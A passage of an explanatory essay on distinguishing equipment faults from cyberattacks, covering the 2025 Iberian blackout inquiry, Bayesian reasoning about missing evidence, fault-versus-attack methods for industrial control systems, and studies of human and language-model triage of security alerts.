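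On the same day, Judge José Luis Calama of the Audiencia Nacional, Spain's national high court, opened a terrorism inquiry. He wrote in his order (Audiencia Nacional, 2025) that the cause was unknown and that cyberterrorism was one possibility. He explained why terrorists might want to attack a power grid and mentioned a 2016 attack in Ukraine, but cited no trace of an intruder in Spain. He also overstated the Ukrainian attack, writing that it had left millions without power, when the blackout had affected part of Kyiv for about an hour. His arguments concerned only the base rate of such attacks, but they did justify asking questions, and he gave the grid operator, the police and a national cybersecurity agency ten days to answer them.

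A government committee did much of the search for signs of an attack and found none. According to its report, published by the prime minister's office, La Moncloa, six teams collected about 133 gigabytes of information from the grid operator and power companies. They started with the 15 minutes before the blackout, then worked back through the previous seven days. They checked the logs for unauthorised logins, malicious code, unexpected commands, and movement from office networks into those that control equipment. They also studied the methods used in earlier attacks on power grids and monitored websites where hackers claim responsibility.

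The committee had to rely on voluntary cooperation and acknowledged gaps in its evidence. Some companies did not store their logs centrally, and others had not collected every record the teams wanted. The teams visited control centres but examined the generating plants through documents and data. Intruders may spend months in a network before they act, so their first entry could easily have fallen outside the seven-day window. But any commands to switch off the power would have fallen inside it, so the window was adequate for the main question.

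Police also went through 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and found no mention of an intrusion, according to El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025*. If controls had moved by themselves, somebody in the control room would probably have said so. Judge Calama closed the case on 12 January 2026, according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026). El Cronista's headline reports that he ruled out sabotage "absolutely", but in the passage the newspaper quotes from the ruling, he absolutely ruled out only the existence of *indications* of computer terrorism.

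### What made the grid collapse

The investigators also had a good alternative explanation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, with leaders from Austria and Hungary, two countries the blackout had not affected. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by a cascade of excessive voltage.

Some power stations help to hold down a grid's voltage by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. On 28 April Spain had less of this help than it needed. One station scheduled to provide it had broken down the evening before, and according to La Moncloa the grid operator did not replace it. Other conventional stations absorbed less than expected, and many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage.

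Soon after noon the grid's voltage and frequency began to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations, but the measures they used also raised the voltage. Equipment that could have lowered it had to be switched by hand, and about 42% of that equipment's capacity was still disconnected at 12:32. Red Eléctrica had called on another power station to help, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

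The collapse took about half a minute. At 12:32:57 generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces. Each loss removed equipment that was holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose and protection systems disconnected more generators, some of them too early because of their settings. The automatic emergency system then cut off customers, which is the right response when generation is short, but it could not stop a cascade of high voltage and may have added to it.

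The panel found "no single cause". Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote its description of a "perfect storm of multiple factors". The chair of ENTSO-E's board had already said in October that nothing in the panel's findings indicated a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The voltage measurements cannot rule out that an attacker started the cascade, because a generator that an intruder switches off has much the same effect on the grid as one that disconnects by itself. The panel never learned why some of the generators had disconnected before the blackout. Their owners said they had no fault recordings, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Some clocks were also not synchronised well enough to put events in order. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) reports that the panel got its data promptly from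 Portugal and France but had serious difficulty getting it from several Spanish companies.

The electrical findings still make sabotage less likely. The grid had also suffered high voltage on 22 April, so it could run into trouble without an attack. An attacker would also have had to choose the right plants within a few minutes of the grid becoming unstable. But the strongest reason to rule out an attack is the search of the control centres, whose records were far better than those of some plants.

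### When finding nothing is evidence

"No evidence of an attack" can mean that investigators looked everywhere and found nothing, or that they had little to examine. The two cases differ in *d*, the probability that a real attack would have left a trace and that the search would have found it. If the search never mistakes an innocent entry for a trace, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio, of attack to no attack, of 1 − *d*.

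Suppose the probability of an attack is 10% before the search. With complete logs and a thorough search, *d* might be 99%, and finding nothing would cut the probability to about 0.1%. If most of the logs are missing and *d* is only 30%, finding nothing would cut it only to about 7%.

The first examination of the Saudi plant belongs at the bottom of this scale because the engineers had logs from the wrong computer. If such an examination had a 5% chance of exposing an intruder, finding nothing would have lowered the probability of an attack only from 10% to 9.5%. Whether the records cover the places an attacker would have used matters more than how much they cover overall.

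In Spain the quality of the records varied from place to place, so a single value of *d* would be misleading. With invented figures again, the initial 10% probability of an attack might be split into 8% for an attack through the control centres and 2% for one made directly on poorly monitored plants. The search would expose 95% of the first kind and 20% of the second. If it finds nothing, the total probability of an attack falls to about 2.2%, four-fifths of it from the plants. A good electrical explanation lowers the figure further. Fitting recorders to the plants before the next blackout would be much more useful than searching the control centres again.

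An attacker may also delete the logs, so investigators need to know why a record is missing. Missing records are not suspicious at a plant that never had a fault recorder, particularly if neighbouring plants lack one too. But investigators have reason to suspect tampering when a log that has run for years stops ten minutes before a shutdown. Storing copies on a separate system makes the logs harder to erase, because an intruder has to break into that system as well.

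Complete logs have a drawback, which is that they contain more innocent oddities for somebody to misread, as the one in Illinois did.

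## Separating faults from attacks in industrial control systems

The investigators in Spain had months to look for a saboteur, but a floodgate operator may have to respond while the water is still rising. Floodgates, like power stations and factories, rely on industrial control systems, in which computers take readings from sensors and send commands to actuators such as pumps and motors. If a sensor reports the wrong water level, a gate can close needlessly and hold up cargo ships, or open at the wrong time and cause a flood.

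An anomaly detector may flag an odd sensor reading, but replacing the sensor is the right remedy only if it is broken. If an intruder is altering the measurements on their way to the controller, the intruder can alter the new sensor's measurements too, and has more time to do damage while the sensor is being replaced. Chockalingam (2020) writes in *Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems* that operators typically assume a technical failure. That assumption is usually correct, but operators who always make it will miss every attack.

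### A Bayesian network for a floodgate

*Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2021) presents a model meant to give Dutch floodgate operators a better method than this habit. The model covers one problem, a sensor that sends incorrect water levels. The operator discovers the problem by comparing the sensor's reading with an ordinary water-level scale beside the gate.

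A Bayesian network is a diagram of questions joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each question. An arrow means the answer to one question changes the probabilities of the answers to another. In a medical network, for example, arrows might run from smoking to lung cancer and bronchitis, and from those diseases to fatigue and shortness of breath. When a doctor enters the known answers, the program uses Bayes' rule to recalculate the probabilities of all the others.

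The floodgate network has the same three layers. The middle layer covers the cause of the incorrect readings, either an intentional attack or an accidental technical failure. The layer above it contains contributory factors, which make one cause or the other more likely. The layer below it contains the results of tests that the operator runs after noticing the problem.

| | Favours an attack | Favours a failure |
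|---|---|---|
| Contributory factors | Easy physical access; easy network access; no check that data are unaltered; software in the sensor; outdated sensor software | Poor maintenance; no shielding against electrical interference; a location exposed to weather, marine growth or passing ships |
| Examples of test results | A second sensor is also wrong; suspicious network traffic; abnormalities in other components | The sensor has no power; its cable has deteriorated; it works again after cleaning or recalibration |

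Some of these clues are weaker than they look. For instance, a storm or a fault in a shared power supply could disrupt both sensors.

### Where the probabilities came from

The researchers first looked for records of real incidents. Experts in the Dutch water sector told them that there had been few or no cyberattacks on their installations, and that the records of attacks and failures were too sensitive to share. The researchers therefore built the model from expert opinion.

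Five people at a workshop and nine who filled in a questionnaire suggested the factors and tests. The researchers sorted the factors into 14 categories and then combined related categories, leaving eight. Five experts checked the resulting diagram and asked for no changes. Ten people from the Dutch water sector then estimated the probabilities separately, and the researchers averaged their answers, giving each person equal weight. Four of the ten gave no usable answer to at least one question.

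Eight factors that can each be present or absent make 256 combinations, which is far too many to ask anyone about. The researchers asked nine questions instead, one about each factor alone and one about the chance of an attack when none of the listed factors is present. A formula known as the DeMorgan model fills in the rest:

probability of attack = [1 − (1 − L) × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …] × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

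L is the probability of an attack when none of the factors is present. Each v is the probability that one attack factor, acting alone, would make an attack the cause. Each d is the probability that the cause is a failure when only one particular failure factor is present. The formula omits absent factors.

The experts' full answers are confidential, but Chockalingam works through a smaller network with made-up probabilities. In this example, an operator knows that access to the sensor is poorly controlled, nobody checks its data for tampering, and maintenance is good. L is 15%, the weak access control has a v of 50%, and the missing data check has a v of 25%. Before any tests, the probability of an attack is therefore 1 − (0.85 × 0.50 × 0.75), or about 68%, with no failure factor present to reduce it.

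The operator then finds abnormalities in other locations, and recalibrating the sensor does not correct its readings. The network's probability of an attack rises to 97.3%, and its probability of a failure falls to 2.7%. The odds of an attack have risen from about 2 to 1 to about 36 to 1, so the two results together have a likelihood ratio of about 17.

This answer depends heavily on the starting probability of 68%. If only 1% of such problems were attacks, the same two test results would raise the probability to 15%. An operator who saw 97% would probably call in a security team and leave the sensor alone, while one who saw 15% might reasonably call the team and check the sensor too.

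The floodgate model has the same weakness. Chockalingam and colleagues published the part of its main probability table that covers sensors with most or all of the attack factors. If all five attack factors are present and no failure factor is, the model starts with a 97% probability of attack. An exposed location reduces this to 24%, and adding poor maintenance and poor shielding reduces it to 2%.

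The figure of 97% looks much too high for a sector that reported few or no attacks. An easily accessible sensor is vulnerable, but that does not mean anyone has tampered with it, and even a well-maintained sensor in a sheltered place can wear out. The formula calculated the 97% from the experts' separate answers, so nobody had to consider whether it was plausible.

### What the floodgate model has not shown

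Chockalingam and colleagues had no access to a working floodgate or a suitable test installation, so they demonstrated the model on two invented scenarios. In the first, a poorly maintained sensor with a worn cable worked again after cleaning, and the model gave a failure as the more likely cause. In the second, strangers could easily reach a well-maintained sensor, a second sensor was also wrong, and the model gave an attack as the more likely cause. These results are unsurprising, because the experts had already said that these clues indicated those causes. They show that the program calculates as intended, but not how often its diagnosis would be right.

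Finding that out would require incidents with known causes. The researchers suggest that some could come from exercises between attacking and defending teams, like those held at a water-treatment test plant in Singapore. They leave open how much confidence an operator should have in the model. The experts gave similar answers to most of the five questions for which the researchers published the spread, but people who have seen few attacks could easily agree on a wrong number.

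The model may also be overconfident, because it treats its test results as independent. A failing network switch could produce both strange traffic and trouble in other components, and the model would count these as two separate signs of attack.

The model also omits human error. An earlier version included a third answer, "others", for cases such as an operator misplacing the sensor. The DeMorgan formula allows only two answers, so the later model must divide the probability between an attack and a technical failure even when neither is the cause.

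*A Prototype Tool for Distinguishing Attacks and Technical Failures* (Abbas, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2021) describes software that can update the starting probabilities from historical data, which could correct an inflated estimate like the 97%. But the historical data must be labelled correctly. If engineers have recorded past attacks as faults, the software will underestimate how common attacks are and be more likely to miss the next one.

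### Asking what the physics allows

A second approach uses equations instead of expert opinion. A leak and a false pump command may disturb a water system in different ways. An engineer who knows the physics can work backwards from the readings to the disturbance, then ask which cause could have produced it.

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, turned this idea into a mathematical test for attacks that send false commands to actuators. They describe a system with the equation

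ẋ = Ax + Bu + η

where x is the state of the system (its water levels, for instance), ẋ is how fast the state is changing, and u is the set of commands. A describes how the system behaves on its own, B describes how commands affect it, and η is the unexplained disturbance. An attacker who adds false commands α can produce only disturbances of the form Bα. A fault f produces a disturbance Ef, where E describes the effects of known faults, which engineers can work out by studying how the equipment fails.

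The test estimates η by comparing the actual readings with the model's predictions. It then calculates

M = distance from η to the nearest possible attack − distance from η to the nearest possible fault

A negative M indicates an attack and a positive M indicates a fault. If M is zero, the test cannot tell them apart.

In Roy and Dey's simulation, false commands disturb the system's two readings in the ratio 3 to 2, while the fault disturbs them in the ratio 2 to 5. A disturbance of 6 in the first reading and 5 in the second would be about 0.8 from the nearest disturbance that false commands could cause and 3.7 from the nearest that the fault could cause. M, the first distance minus the second, would be about −2.9, so the test would classify the disturbance as an attack.

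Roy and Dey tried one fault and one attack, and the test identified both. In the fault case, it gave the wrong sign or no answer for the first 0.2 seconds, while the estimate of the disturbance was settling. These two cases in a small simulated system illustrate the method but don't show how it would perform in a noisy factory.

The method works only if sensors measure the whole state of the system and the attacker is not falsifying their readings. A fault and an attack must not happen at the same time, and the engineers must know the system's equations and its possible faults fairly accurately.

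Even then, a fault and an attack can be told apart only if they disturb the system differently. Roy and Dey call an attack that reproduces the effect of a fault a "fault-mimicking" cyberattack. In their two-reading example, an exact imitation is impossible because the attack always disturbs the readings in the ratio 3 to 2, and the fault disturbs them in the ratio 2 to 5. But an attacker who gained control of a second actuator with a different effect could combine the two to produce any disturbance, including the fault's. A real fault would then give an M of zero, and the slightest error in the estimate would make it negative, so the test would classify the fault as an attack.

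A fault in a single actuator can have the same physical effect as an attack. A valve that sticks half open affects the water in the same way as one that an intruder is holding half open, so a model of the water can't be used to tell them apart. An operator would have to look at the commands the valve received.

### Adding evidence from the network

Müller, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *CyPhERS*, combined physical readings with network traffic. Their system first learns how each reading and each feature of the traffic normally behaves. It then flags departures from the pattern, noting whether a value is too high or too low and whether it has frozen or disappeared. A person or a program interprets the combination of flags, using rules like these:

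| Physical readings | Network traffic | Signs of malicious activity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Normal | None | Physical fault |
| Normal | Abnormal | Present | Cyberattack without physical effects |
| Normal | Abnormal | None | Network fault |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Present | Cyberattack with physical effects |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | None | Network fault with physical effects |

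Signs of malicious activity include contact with an unknown device and unusual connection requests. The system learns only from normal operation, in this case 57 minutes of data, so it doesn't need examples of past attacks, which are scarce.

Müller and colleagues applied it to recordings from a test installation in which pumps and valves moved water between eight tanks. The recordings contained 20 attacks and nine faults. In eight of the attacks, an intruder intercepted messages between devices and could alter them. In five others, the intruder disconnected devices by flooding them with requests, and in the remaining seven, the intruder searched the controllers for weaknesses. The faults were three leaks and six breakdowns of pumps or sensors.

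The researchers matched the flags with patterns they had defined beforehand, and report that they could identify every type of attack and fault. During one leak, for example, one tank was too empty, the tank connected to it was too full, and the network traffic showed no sign of an intruder. During one attack, two tanks also had abnormal levels, but both of their controllers had communicated with an unknown device. The intruder had falsified the water levels the controllers sent each other, so a pump did not switch on.

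In the first set of recordings, every interception was visible in the network traffic before it affected the tanks. A system that monitored only the tanks would have detected these attacks later, or missed them if they never affected the water.

Müller and colleagues give no overall error rate, because the recordings contained wrong labels and unlabelled events. One label named a sensor that did not communicate with the controller supposedly under attack, and the flags correctly identified a different one. The results are encouraging but do not show how often an operator would be misled. The installation also repeated the same filling and emptying cycle, which is much easier to learn than the output of a wind farm.

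The attacks were also fairly easy to recognise, because they came from an extra computer attached to the network. The Triton intruders in Saudi Arabia worked from a workstation that the plant's own engineers used. If an intruder like that caused abnormal traffic without any obviously malicious sign, these rules would point to a network fault. The rules could also misclassify a genuine leak as an attack if a technician connected an unfamiliar laptop to investigate it.

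### Following one number through the system

A more detailed way to combine the evidence is to follow a measurement from the equipment to the program that uses it. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that manages distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. The method compares the measurement recorded in the field, the copy in the network message, and the value in the program's log. It also maps how the program uses the measurement in later calculations, so an analyst can find where a value goes wrong.

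If all three records agree on a value far outside the normal range, and nothing unexpected happens inside the program, the method points to a fault. If the field measurement differs from the network message, someone may have changed the value in transit, an attack called false data injection. If a value goes wrong only during the program's calculations, an attacker may have corrupted the computer's memory.

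Ahsan and colleagues tested this method on five constructed incidents. In the first, a fault produced an abnormal reading of about 1,972,000, and the same figure appeared in all three records. In the second, an attacker changed a reading from about 1,157,000 to 1,430,000 before it reached the program. The third and fourth were attacks on the program's memory. The method led to the correct cause in all four of these incidents.

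The researchers designed the fifth incident to make the method fail. A real fault again produced a reading of about 1,972,000, but this time an attacker changed the value in the network message to about 1,897,000. The records no longer matched, so the analyst attributed the incident to false data injection and missed the fault.

That answer was partly right, since somebody had tampered with the message. But an operator who only blocked the intruder would leave the faulty equipment in service. The mistake comes from looking for a single cause. The floodgate model also has to choose between an attack and a failure, and Roy and Dey assume that the two never happen together. With CyPhERS, however, the researchers could tell physical faults from the overlapping after-effects of attacks on other tanks by seeing which tanks were involved.

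Five incidents are far too few to estimate an accuracy rate, and the researchers generated the sequences of events themselves. The method also needs an experienced analyst to choose which part of the program to examine and to draw the final conclusion. Ahsan and colleagues hope to build a larger test with a partner in the energy industry.

Their method also relies on the first record in the chain being accurate. If an attacker falsified a reading inside the measuring device, before anything recorded it, all three records would show the same abnormal value and the method would classify the attack as a fault.

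### When the attacker imitates a fault

The malicious program Stuxnet made sabotage look like ordinary equipment failure. It infected the controllers of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium and occasionally made some of them run at damaging speeds, while feeding the monitoring system recordings of normal operation. Because centrifuges are delicate and sometimes break on their own, engineers could easily blame the losses on poor parts or bad handling.

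Stuxnet would have defeated most of the methods above, at least in their simple forms. Roy and Dey's test needs genuine sensor readings, but Stuxnet falsified them. CyPhERS looks for contact with unknown devices, but Stuxnet spread through computers that the engineers already trusted. The physical damage resembled what wear and faulty parts can cause.

Imitation weakens physical evidence by changing its likelihood ratio. If a vibration pattern occurs in 60% of bearing failures but in only 2% of attacks by people who know nothing about bearings, it is 30 times as likely in a failure. Finding the pattern would then reduce the probability of an attack from 10% to about 0.4%.

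If half of all attackers learn to copy bearing failures perfectly, the pattern will occur in about 31% of attacks, and finding it will reduce the probability of an attack only to 5.4%. If every attacker can copy it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. An engineer who still relied on the old figures would be 99.6% sure that a bearing had failed, even though the vibration could no longer help distinguish a failure from an attack.

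An attacker who knows how a diagnostic model works can also choose neglected equipment, where an attack is more likely to be mistaken for a fault. The floodgate model starts with a 2% probability of attack for a badly maintained, unshielded sensor in an exposed place, even when intruders can easily get access to it. Better maintenance would therefore make attacks easier to recognise as well as making failures rarer.

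An attacker who imitates faults can do only the kind of damage that faults do. To do more damage, the attacker has to cause more apparent faults, and their number may reveal the attack. If a plant normally has two bearing failures a year, the chance of eight or more in a year is only about one in 900, assuming that the failures are independent. The series may therefore look suspicious even if each failure looks ordinary. A bad batch of bearings could also explain the series, but engineers can check where the parts came from.

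### Evidence the attacker cannot reach

One response to imitation is to collect evidence the attacker cannot alter, such as the water level shown on the scale at the floodgate. An intruder on the network can change what the sensor reports but not the scale, so the operator can compare the two and discover that the sensor reading is false. A separate instrument measuring centrifuge speed could have let engineers facing Stuxnet detect false readings in the same way.

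A broken sensor would also disagree with the scale, though, so the disagreement alone cannot separate a fault from an attack. That requires evidence about the cause as well as the state of the equipment. Sometimes the false reading itself provides a clue. A broken display may freeze or go blank, but it is unlikely to show the small, plausible changes of a healthy machine while the real machine is speeding up.

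Engineers can also compare the program in a controller with a trusted copy kept offline. For illustration, the comparison might find an unauthorised change in 90% of attacks and in 1% of faults, perhaps because somebody forgot to record an update. If the probability of an attack was 10% beforehand, finding a change would raise it to 91%, and finding none would lower it to about 1%. The comparison can therefore help engineers tell attacks from faults even if the physical evidence has become worthless.

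But the comparison has to be as hard to tamper with as its users believe. Stuxnet hid its changes from engineers who examined a controller through an infected computer. If half of all attackers could do this, the comparison would find a change in only 45% of attacks. This would weaken the evidence from finding no change more than the evidence from finding one. Finding a change would still raise the probability of an attack to 83%, but finding none would reduce it only to 6%.

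Evidence from outside the control system is therefore a good defense against imitation, but only if the defenders have correctly judged what the attacker can reach. It also costs money, and someone has to install the separate instrument or save the trusted copy before an incident begins.

Some checks take little effort. For example, an operator who replaces a suspect water-level sensor can put the old one in a tank of known depth. If it reads correctly, the sensor was probably not the problem, and the operator should check the cable, the controller and the network before trusting the new sensor's readings.

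## Deciding which security alerts are attacks

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's networks and machines for intruders. Its members have to decide thousands of times a day whether an alert is a sign of an attack, a question that floodgate operators may rarely face with a sensor reading.

Detection rules describe possible signs of an attack, such as fifty failed logins in a minute. Software checks logs from computers and network equipment against these rules and raises an alert when something matches. In triage, a junior analyst reviews each alert and either closes it or passes it to more experienced colleagues. A closed alert may never be reviewed again. Some alerts also set off an automatic response, such as blocking an internet address, disabling a user's account or isolating a computer from the network.

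*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually detailed record of this work over four years at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre's nine-person security team introduced automatic blocking in 2020. Over the next 19 months the blocking dealt with 45% of alerts, which left about 13,800 a day, or roughly 1,500 per team member. The researchers sorted all 14.4 million alerts from those months by cause.

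| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Only 1,114 alerts came from successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from a single break-in. In November 2021 an intruder entered a server through a database account that had no password, which set off no alert. The alerts began when the intruder used the server to scan other computers, and an analyst noticed them about three and a half hours later. Over the four years, four of the 11 successful attacks set off no network alert, so even perfect triage would have missed them.

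### Benign triggers and the 99% figure

Analysts call an alert a benign trigger when the rule has matched correctly but the activity is legitimate. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports an example from an analyst whose customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". The same words are a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alert for an attack on the customer's website. The analyst could not turn the rule off, because a real attacker might use the command.

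A false alarm in the narrower sense comes from a bad rule or bad data, and the remedy is to fix whichever is at fault. Recognising a benign trigger takes local knowledge. At the Illinois centre, 2.7 million of the 7.1 million benign triggers came from outside companies that the centre had hired to test its defences. An analyst elsewhere told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of strange network traffic that even the networking team could not explain. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the analysts.

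The common claim that 99% of security alerts are false positives comes from one of the 21 people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed. This lead analyst at a British security company said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". That was an impression of one workplace, and nobody measured it. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these alarms were benign triggers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the detection software worked. Later writers nevertheless presented it as a finding. For example, *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites the same paper for the claim that "empirical studies report false-positive rates approaching 99%".

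Other answers in the 2022 research varied widely. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, one said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The share also depends on whether failed attempts count as attacks. At the Illinois centre, 99.99% of alerts did not come from a successful attack, but more than a quarter came from somebody attempting one.

Too many harmless alarms make security teams distrust alerts, a problem they call alert fatigue. Managers can make it worse by judging analysts on how many cases they close, as some centres do, because this rewards hasty dismissals. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they felt the opposite pressure, to report anything suspicious in case the customer later blamed them for missing it.

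Human triage is also an imperfect safeguard. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from that centre. Their decisions were right 83% of the time, but they could hardly ever justify them correctly. Analysts who cannot explain a decision will find it hard to teach a colleague or a machine how to make it.

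### How language models missed the attacks

Language models can search logs and explain their conclusions, so they are obvious candidates for triage. In October 2026, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues introduced a test for them called ALERT-BENCH in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. It replays four days of recorded activity on a company network, including a multi-stage attack, through the kind of log-searching software that analysts use. The sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 relate to the attack.

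The model gets one alert at a time and has to find the rest of the evidence itself. It can look up related alerts, follow a user or an internet address through the logs, count events and look for unusual patterns. It then escalates or dismisses the alert. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising this work, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Some of the counts below are calculated from their published rates and totals.

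| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Innocent alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | One pass, with up to three searches | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
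| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest and cheapest method did best. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most attacks.

Many of the mistakes followed empty searches. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches found any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty search is weak evidence that an alert is harmless if the search covered the wrong place, as at the Saudi plant, and a single hostile request to a website may leave no other trace. Part of the pattern may arise because some attacks are harder to investigate, which leads to both empty searches and wrong answers. About two-thirds of the missed attacks came from investigations that had found some records, so empty searches don't explain all the mistakes.

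Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 errors and turning 79 right answers into wrong ones. In 74 of the 95 cases it had found no new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine mostly raised new false alarms, while Chain-of-Verification also dismissed many attacks it had caught.

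The methods often missed different attacks, and together the five caught 199 of the 225. A centre could therefore run all five and escalate every alert that any of them flagged. On this sample, doing so would still have missed 26 attacks and would also have sent analysts 143 innocent alerts.

### Making dismissal harder than escalation

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA that treats dismissal as the riskier decision, because it can end the investigation. It divides the work among four programs, three of which use a language model:

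- The Strategist decides what to search for and must commit itself to a verdict.
- The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records an empty result separately from a failed search.
- The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
- The Judge makes the final decision or orders another round of searching, up to a limit of three rounds.

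The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, and either a positive innocent explanation or a sufficiently thorough search to dismiss one. In one example, a user logged in to an email account seven times in three minutes from a single internal address. The Strategist called this an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary pointed out that no logins had failed and that an email program reconnecting would look the same, and the Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

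On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven of the attacks, or 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), of which only 12 were false alarms. It also made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, while the other methods made roughly equal numbers. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

The debate among the programs probably contributed less than this suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, correctly each time, but only to cancel false alarms. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had dismissed. Every investigation ended in the first round, so the Judge never used its power to demand more evidence.

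A smaller comparison on 300 alerts supports the same conclusion. Without the Adversary or the Judge, the Strategist caught 50 of 54 attacks and raised five false alarms. The full system also caught 50 and raised one false alarm, but used more than five times as much text. Most of the reduction in missed attacks therefore seems to come from the Strategist's instructions and the way the system records evidence. A centre could cheaply copy the instructions, which state that a missed attack does far more harm than a needless escalation, and that finding no related events does not show that an alert is innocent.

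### Two rules that beat AIDA

A weakness in the ALERT-BENCH alerts affects all these results. By Tsegai and colleagues' count, two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the innocent ones. Both rules respond to web server error messages, which the attacker caused by guessing addresses on the site and probing it for vulnerabilities.

| Method | Attacks missed | Innocent alerts escalated |
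|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 |
| Escalating every alert from the two rules | 5 | 0 |

Someone who had read that list could catch 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms and no language model. This would be a bad policy in most workplaces, where broken links and badly written programs also cause web errors. It works here because no innocent activity in the sample set off either rule. The models were not given this information, so they still had a real task and their failures are informative. But AIDA's high score does not show that it can separate an attack from innocent activity that sets off the same rule, which is the hard part of triage.

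AIDA's developers also had a chance to learn what these attacks looked like, because they adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. The finished instructions include the advice that, for scanning and similar events, the alert itself may contain the only evidence. This advice is sensible and fits the great majority of the benchmark's attacks.

A second recording is a somewhat better test of AIDA, because the developers left the instructions unchanged and the attack included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of 317 innocent ones. It missed the remaining attack alert after searching for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, and all three language-model programs accepted the limited result. Twenty attack alerts are too few to estimate the miss rate well, but the results suggest that AIDA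 isn't fitted to just one recording.

### What an escalation is worth at work

Attacks make up 18% of the main sample, so most escalations are bound to look good. AIDA escalated 96.9% of attack alerts and about 1.2% of innocent ones, which gives an escalation a likelihood ratio of about 83. If those rates held elsewhere, different base rates would give these results:

| Attacks among all alerts | AIDA's escalations that are attacks | Direct-Prompt's escalations that are attacks |
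|---|---|---|
| 18% (ALERT-BENCH) | 95% | 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 38% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 6% |

Direct-Prompt's figures are based on a single false alarm, so its true false-alarm rate could easily be several times higher. The figures still show AIDA's tradeoff for catching more attacks.

Escalating alerts to analysts can be very useful even if only 8% of the escalated alerts are attacks. Among 10,000 alerts with ten attacks, AIDA would escalate about 127, including nearly all the attacks. A team can investigate 127 alerts far more carefully than 10,000. But if the system disabled an account after each escalation, it would disable about twelve innocent accounts for every one involved in an attack.

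The relevant line of the table depends on what the centre wants to find. Nearly all the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH come from somebody probing a website from outside. The Illinois centre would have counted much of this as failed attempts, which made up 27% of its alerts, so 18% is plausible for a system meant to recognise hostile probing. Successful attacks produced only about one alert in 13,000 there. ALERT-BENCH provides little evidence about successful attacks. Only two of its attack alerts come from an intruder gaining more control over a computer, and AIDA missed one of them.

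Alerts from working centres may also be harder to sort. Wei and colleagues tested a different team of AI agents on alerts from real businesses, and its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent. The team's rate is much higher than the 1.2% that Tsegai and colleagues reported, although the two studies used different definitions and models, so their figures are not directly comparable.

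There is a case for improving the rules instead. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that machine learning in security centres is an "end of pipe" solution, which deals with large numbers of alerts that better rules would have prevented. Improving the rules would help where they are badly written, but it would help the furniture seller less, because that rule has to stay.

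### Why GPT-5 scored 98%

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) seems to contradict the poor results of the five simple methods. The study tested language models on 100 alerts, half of them from attacks. GPT-5 caught 48 of the 50 attacks and raised no false alarms. On 35 further alerts, it caught four of five attacks and again raised no false alarms.

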